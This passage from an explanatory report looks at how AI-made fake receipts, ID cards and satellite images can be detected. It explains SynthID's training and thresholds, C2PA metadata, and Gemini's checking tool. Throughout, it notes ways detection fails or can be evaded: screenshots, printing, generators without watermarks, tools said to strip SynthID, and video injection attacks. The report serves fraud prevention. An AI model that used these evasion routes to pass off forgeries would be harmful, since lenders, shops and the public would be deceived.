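Other cases and warnings add little evidence about this model. The loan arrests in Gurugram, a city near Delhi, are accusations unless a court convicts, and the credit bureau Experian's August 2026 warning does not record any losses, so neither proves that Nano Banana Pro cost a lender money. An earlier survey by Experian and the research firm Forrester, which Das and colleagues cite, measured concern, finding that 69% of organisations thought their identity checks inadequate against AI-made documents.

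Large totals for identity fraud are even less useful here. The same survey of research puts US losses at about $27 billion in 2024, but that figure predates the model and includes every method of stealing or inventing an identity. Wu and colleagues report that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud that one verification company, Entrust, detected in the year to August 2024, but that category includes ordinary image editing.

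The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that fraud is rare, because a successful fake gives a shop no reason to investigate. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers allegedly using altered pictures of spoiled or damaged goods. In those reports, platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the images. Even when an investigator proves that a document is fake, the file may not show which tool produced it.

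Experts may also overestimate their ability to spot fakes, because someone who accepts a good fake does not learn that it was one. An expert named Pay told ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, "I’ve yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me", but this may be true only of the fakes Pay has recognised. Pay's more useful point is that a company that approves claims without proper checks has a problem whether or not the receipts come from AI.

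### Checks that do not depend on a convincing picture

The strongest checks rely on something an image model cannot create, such as a matching entry in the issuer's records or a valid digital signature in an Aadhaar card's QR code. A code copied from a real card would still pass the signature test, so a bank must also check that the signed details match the card and the applicant.

Software can similarly verify the contents of a passport chip cryptographically. The chip is much harder to fake than a photo of the page, but Das and colleagues point out that the check needs a suitable reader and does not suit many remote applications. A criminal may also relay data from a genuine chip held elsewhere. None of these checks alone proves that the applicant is the rightful holder.

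Companies can catch receipts for invented purchases by matching them to company card payments, however realistic the receipts look. A match confirms the merchant, date and amount but usually not what the employee bought, so a personal purchase can still go unnoticed. Cash purchases can't be checked this way. For screenshots of bank transfers, Wu and colleagues recommend checking the ledger to see whether the money arrived.

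Comparing the numbers within and across an applicant's documents is cheaper and needs no outside access. It produced every valid warning in the loan study, mostly from mismatches inside a single file, but it works only when forgers make mistakes. Consistent numbers do not prove that a bank issued the statement, and an honest applicant's documents may not match because the applicant has several accounts or an old address. A lender that needs more certainty can get the statement directly from the bank.

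Asking for a video of the card being tilted is still a visual check, but a forger must produce more than one convincing view. Vinogradov cites advice from Singapore's financial regulator to ask for such a video, because a printed copy or a still image cannot reproduce the shifting hologram. The check is weaker if an attacker can feed the system a prepared video in place of the live camera, which Das and colleagues call an injection attack. The bank also needs some assurance that the recording came from a real camera.

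Claims for damaged goods remain the hardest to check. An order record can prove that a customer bought a tray of eggs, but no database records how many arrived broken. A shop can ask for the item back, send someone to inspect it, or consider the customer's history of claims. For a refund of a few dollars, only checking the history is likely to be worth the cost.

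## How do Google's watermark and checking tool work, and what do they miss?

Google uses the SynthID watermark, C2PA metadata and a visible sparkle to mark Nano Banana Pro's images. SynthID is the hardest of the three to lose by accident. If Google's software finds it, AI almost certainly made or edited at least part of the image. An image may still be fake if the software finds nothing, because the forger may have used a model that doesn't add the watermark, or later changes may have damaged it.

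### From finished image to verdict

Google announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023. Two years later, *SynthID-Image*, a Google DeepMind paper (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), explained how the image version works. It uses two neural networks, an encoder that adds the watermark and a decoder that detects it. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of the finished picture. Because it does not depend on how the image model works, Google can use one system for all its models and offer it to other companies.

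During training, the encoder marks an image and the software then alters it at random, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing it. The decoder must tell the result from an unmarked image that has gone through similar changes. In the paper's notation, training minimises

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ the random change. ℓ is the penalty for wrong answers, where +1 means marked and −1 means unmarked. The condition at the end keeps the watermark invisible by capping d, a measure of how different the marked and original images look, at ε.

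The decoder gives each image a score, and Google turns that score into an answer by setting a threshold based on images it already knows to be marked or unmarked. Suppose Google has 9,999 unmarked images and only four score at least as high as the new one. Counting the new image, that is five in 10,000, or 0.05%. If Google tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the software reports a watermark. A similar comparison with marked images can rule a watermark out. If the score does not clearly support either answer, the software can decline to give one.

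The watermark can also carry a short message, which Google can use to tell different companies' images apart. In the version for partners, the message is 136 bits long.

SynthID is a watermark in the picture itself, not metadata, as press accounts sometimes describe it. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, but it copies the picture, so the watermark may survive.

### Invisible or robust?

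A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see. Gowal and colleagues measured this trade-off for SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, and for several rival methods.

To test how visible the watermarks were, the researchers showed people marked and unmarked versions of 1,000 AI-made images and asked them to look for flaws, collecting 10,000 ratings for each method. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. An older method called StegaStamp added the most, but its watermark was still detectable in every image after the researchers added visual noise.

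The robustness test applied 30 kinds of everyday edits to 10,000 photographs, with the decoder set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The decoder found SynthID-O in 99.98% of the marked photographs when the strength of the edits varied at random, and in 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. Detection was lowest, at 98.06%, for severe combinations of edits. WAM, the next-best method overall, had detection rates of 90.62% with edits of random strength and 83.37% with the most severe ones.

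The results are impressive, but Google ran the tests itself, and on photographs, not documents. Gowal and colleagues say that black-and-white pictures, logos in a few flat colours and nearly uniform images are harder to watermark because the signal is either easier to see or more fragile. Google can choose to leave the plainest images unmarked. Receipts and screenshots of headlines are mostly plain background, so detection rates for them could be lower.

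Google's instructions for users, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, say that a check may be inconclusive if the image has too little detail or the edit was too small. Changing one amount on a genuine receipt is a small edit, though Google does not say how small an edit must be to cause this problem.

### The visible mark and the metadata

At launch, Google kept the visible sparkle on images made by free users and AI Pro subscribers. It removed the mark for Ultra subscribers and in AI Studio, its tool for developers, because professionals want a clean image.

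Anyone else can crop out the sparkle, so it helps mainly when the person sharing an image is careless or isn't trying to hide its origin. SynthID is meant to cover the remaining cases, as it did when fact-checkers used it to expose the fake photograph of Maduro's arrest.

C2PA metadata, which Google's checking tools label Content Credentials, holds more information than either mark. It can list the tools used on a file and the company that signed the record, and the signature lets software detect tampering. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Google would add this metadata to Nano Banana Pro images made in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Vertex AI, its platform for businesses.

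Metadata is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and file format changes as causes. An honest person can remove it without knowing it was there, so missing metadata is no reason to suspect or trust a file.

The usual reply is that metadata and watermarks make up for each other's weaknesses, since a watermark can survive a screenshot and metadata can give a fuller history. Unlike SynthID, intact metadata can also support the claim that a photograph is genuine, because some camera makers and news organisations sign their own pictures under the same standard.

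### The check in the Gemini app

When a user asks the Gemini app whether Google AI made an image, Gemini checks it for a SynthID watermark. Kohli and Richardson explain that Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" to give more context.

A detected watermark is strong evidence, but Gemini's opinion that a picture looks natural is very weak evidence. When Tan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to judge images by appearance, it recognised only 7% of Nano Banana Pro's fakes. Gemini can give both kinds of evidence in the same fluent reply, so the user has to notice which one it is relying on. Gizmodo pointed out at launch that Gemini is also less able to judge images from other companies' tools.

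A positive SynthID result shows that Google's AI made or edited all or part of an image, but not whether the edit was dishonest. If a customer used Google AI to brighten a dark photo of a genuine receipt, the photo could produce the same result as a forgery. A shop should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask for the original photo, not as proof of fraud.

### Who would run the check?

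Chadha, who made the fake Aadhaar and PAN cards, doubted that anyone would run every identity document through Gemini, and Google's limits support that doubt. The app requires users to sign in and accepts one file at a time. Google says it allows about ten image checks in 24 hours, so one account would need about 1,000 days to check 10,000 receipts.

The best answer is to automate the check so that the clerk doesn't have to decide whether to run it. A shop's software could check every picture as it arrives, and social networks could do the same with uploads. Gowal and colleagues designed the decoder to run quickly because they expect companies to check most of the content shared on the web. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that Google was inviting organisations to apply for early access to an API for this purpose. The objection is therefore weaker against automated checks than against those that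 rely on individual users.

Automated checking helps less with a printed card, because a hotel receptionist would have to photograph the card before uploading it. Printing and photographing an image change its colours, sharpness and angle all at once. The edits in Google's experiment fell into categories such as colour, noise and overlays, so the results do not show how often the watermark would survive on a printed card.

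### What a negative result is worth

Google tells users that if the check does not detect SynthID, Google AI did not create or edit the image. This claim is too strong, because Google warns in the same instructions that the check may miss the watermark after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful and draws no firm conclusion when its checking tool finds nothing.

Even a correct negative result rules out only the tools that the check covers. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 receipts, of which 100 are fake. Google's model made half of the fakes, and the check catches 90% of that half with no false alarms.

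| | Receipts | Fakes among them | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Flagged | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Not flagged | 9,955 | 55 | about 0.55% |

The check is worth running because it has caught 45 fakes at little cost. But a receipt that passes is about half as likely to be fake as one nobody has checked. An employee who treats "no watermark found" as "genuine" could approve fakes that a closer look at the numbers would have caught.

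Better detection of Google's own images would hardly help. Even if the check caught all 50 of them, about 0.50% of the remaining receipts would still be fake. Wider adoption of watermarks the check can read would help more. If 80 of the 100 fakes came from models that used one, a 90% detection rate would cut that share to about 0.28%.

At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in Google's experiment, the check would also flag about ten genuine receipts along with the 45 fakes, so about 18% of its flags would be wrong. That is still far better than the untrained reviewers did in the Montréal study.

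The illustration is also optimistic because real forgers can choose their tools. People in the Montréal study found Flux-2-Max's fakes nearly as hard to spot as Nano Banana Pro's, and Google does not name Flux's developer among the companies using SynthID. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that people have published tools they say can remove SynthID.

### The Google Earth withdrawal

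In the summer of 2026, Google found that watermarking alone did not make an image tool acceptable. On 30 July it added Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, which let users alter satellite and aerial views by typing a request. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested picturing a community garden on an empty lot.

Within hours, researchers had made fake images of bomb craters, waves of refugees and nuclear power plants. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda made an image with a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Researcher Henk van Ess reported that the tool refused none of his requests, according to Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy*.

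Google replied that every image carried SynthID, and that anyone unsure about one could ask Gemini or use Lens, its visual search tool. Korda objected that this left the checking to viewers, and that a casual viewer would not bother. Tech Brew reported a visible Gemini mark that was easy to crop out, but Fortune (2026) reported that the images had only invisible watermarks.

Some checks gave the wrong answer. According to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, a Google verification tool found no SynthID in van Ess's images, and the fact-checking team BBC Verify got Gemini to call its fakes real. Politis' *BBC*, a summary of the BBC's report, says more mildly that some detection systems were not always effective.

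Neither account establishes why the check failed. The copies may have lost the watermark, or Gemini may have relied on its own reasoning. The failures show that Google's assurance was too broad, but not how often its check fails.

Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, saying it would work on "stronger guardrails". Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* reports that Google still defended the watermarking and stressed that the images had not appeared in the main Google Earth view for other users. But BOOM reports that Google conceded its critics' points that users expect Google Earth to show places as they really are and that some were sharing screenshots of the generated images.

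WNYC carried a warning that fake satellite images would make governments more likely to dismiss real ones as fake. SynthID does little to counter such denials, because the lack of a watermark doesn't prove that an image is real.

### Where checking stands in late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026. For more than a year before that, only selected testers could use it, Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The site checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google plans to add Apple. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs has also adopted SynthID, according to InfoQ.

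People can also check files in Google's Gemini app, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The Gemini app accepts files of up to 100 MB, and videos must be under 90 seconds and audio under an hour.

Different checking tools can give different results for the same image. In August, the Gemini app recognised SynthID only in content from Google's own AI, even though other companies had begun using the watermark. That version could miss the watermark in a fake receipt made with ChatGPT, while the new website could detect it.

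OpenAI's adoption of SynthID matters most for fake documents, since its tools made the best-known fake receipts. OpenAI had been adding C2PA metadata to images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it said it would also put SynthID in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and in July it extended the watermark to audio. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to make AI-generated media detectable.

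The coverage still has gaps. Images that OpenAI's tools made before the change have no SynthID watermark. OpenAI also exempts some older models that it plans to retire from its API, including GPT-Image-1.5, one of the generators in the Montréal study. OpenAI adds only metadata to PDFs, a common format for bank statements and payslips.

OpenAI's public checking page accepts images, audio and PDFs but checks only for OpenAI's signals. Businesses can build the same check into their software through an API, which is free up to a limit. OpenAI offers higher limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but not for commercial fraud prevention, so a large online shop that wanted to check every refund photo would have to stay within the standard limit.
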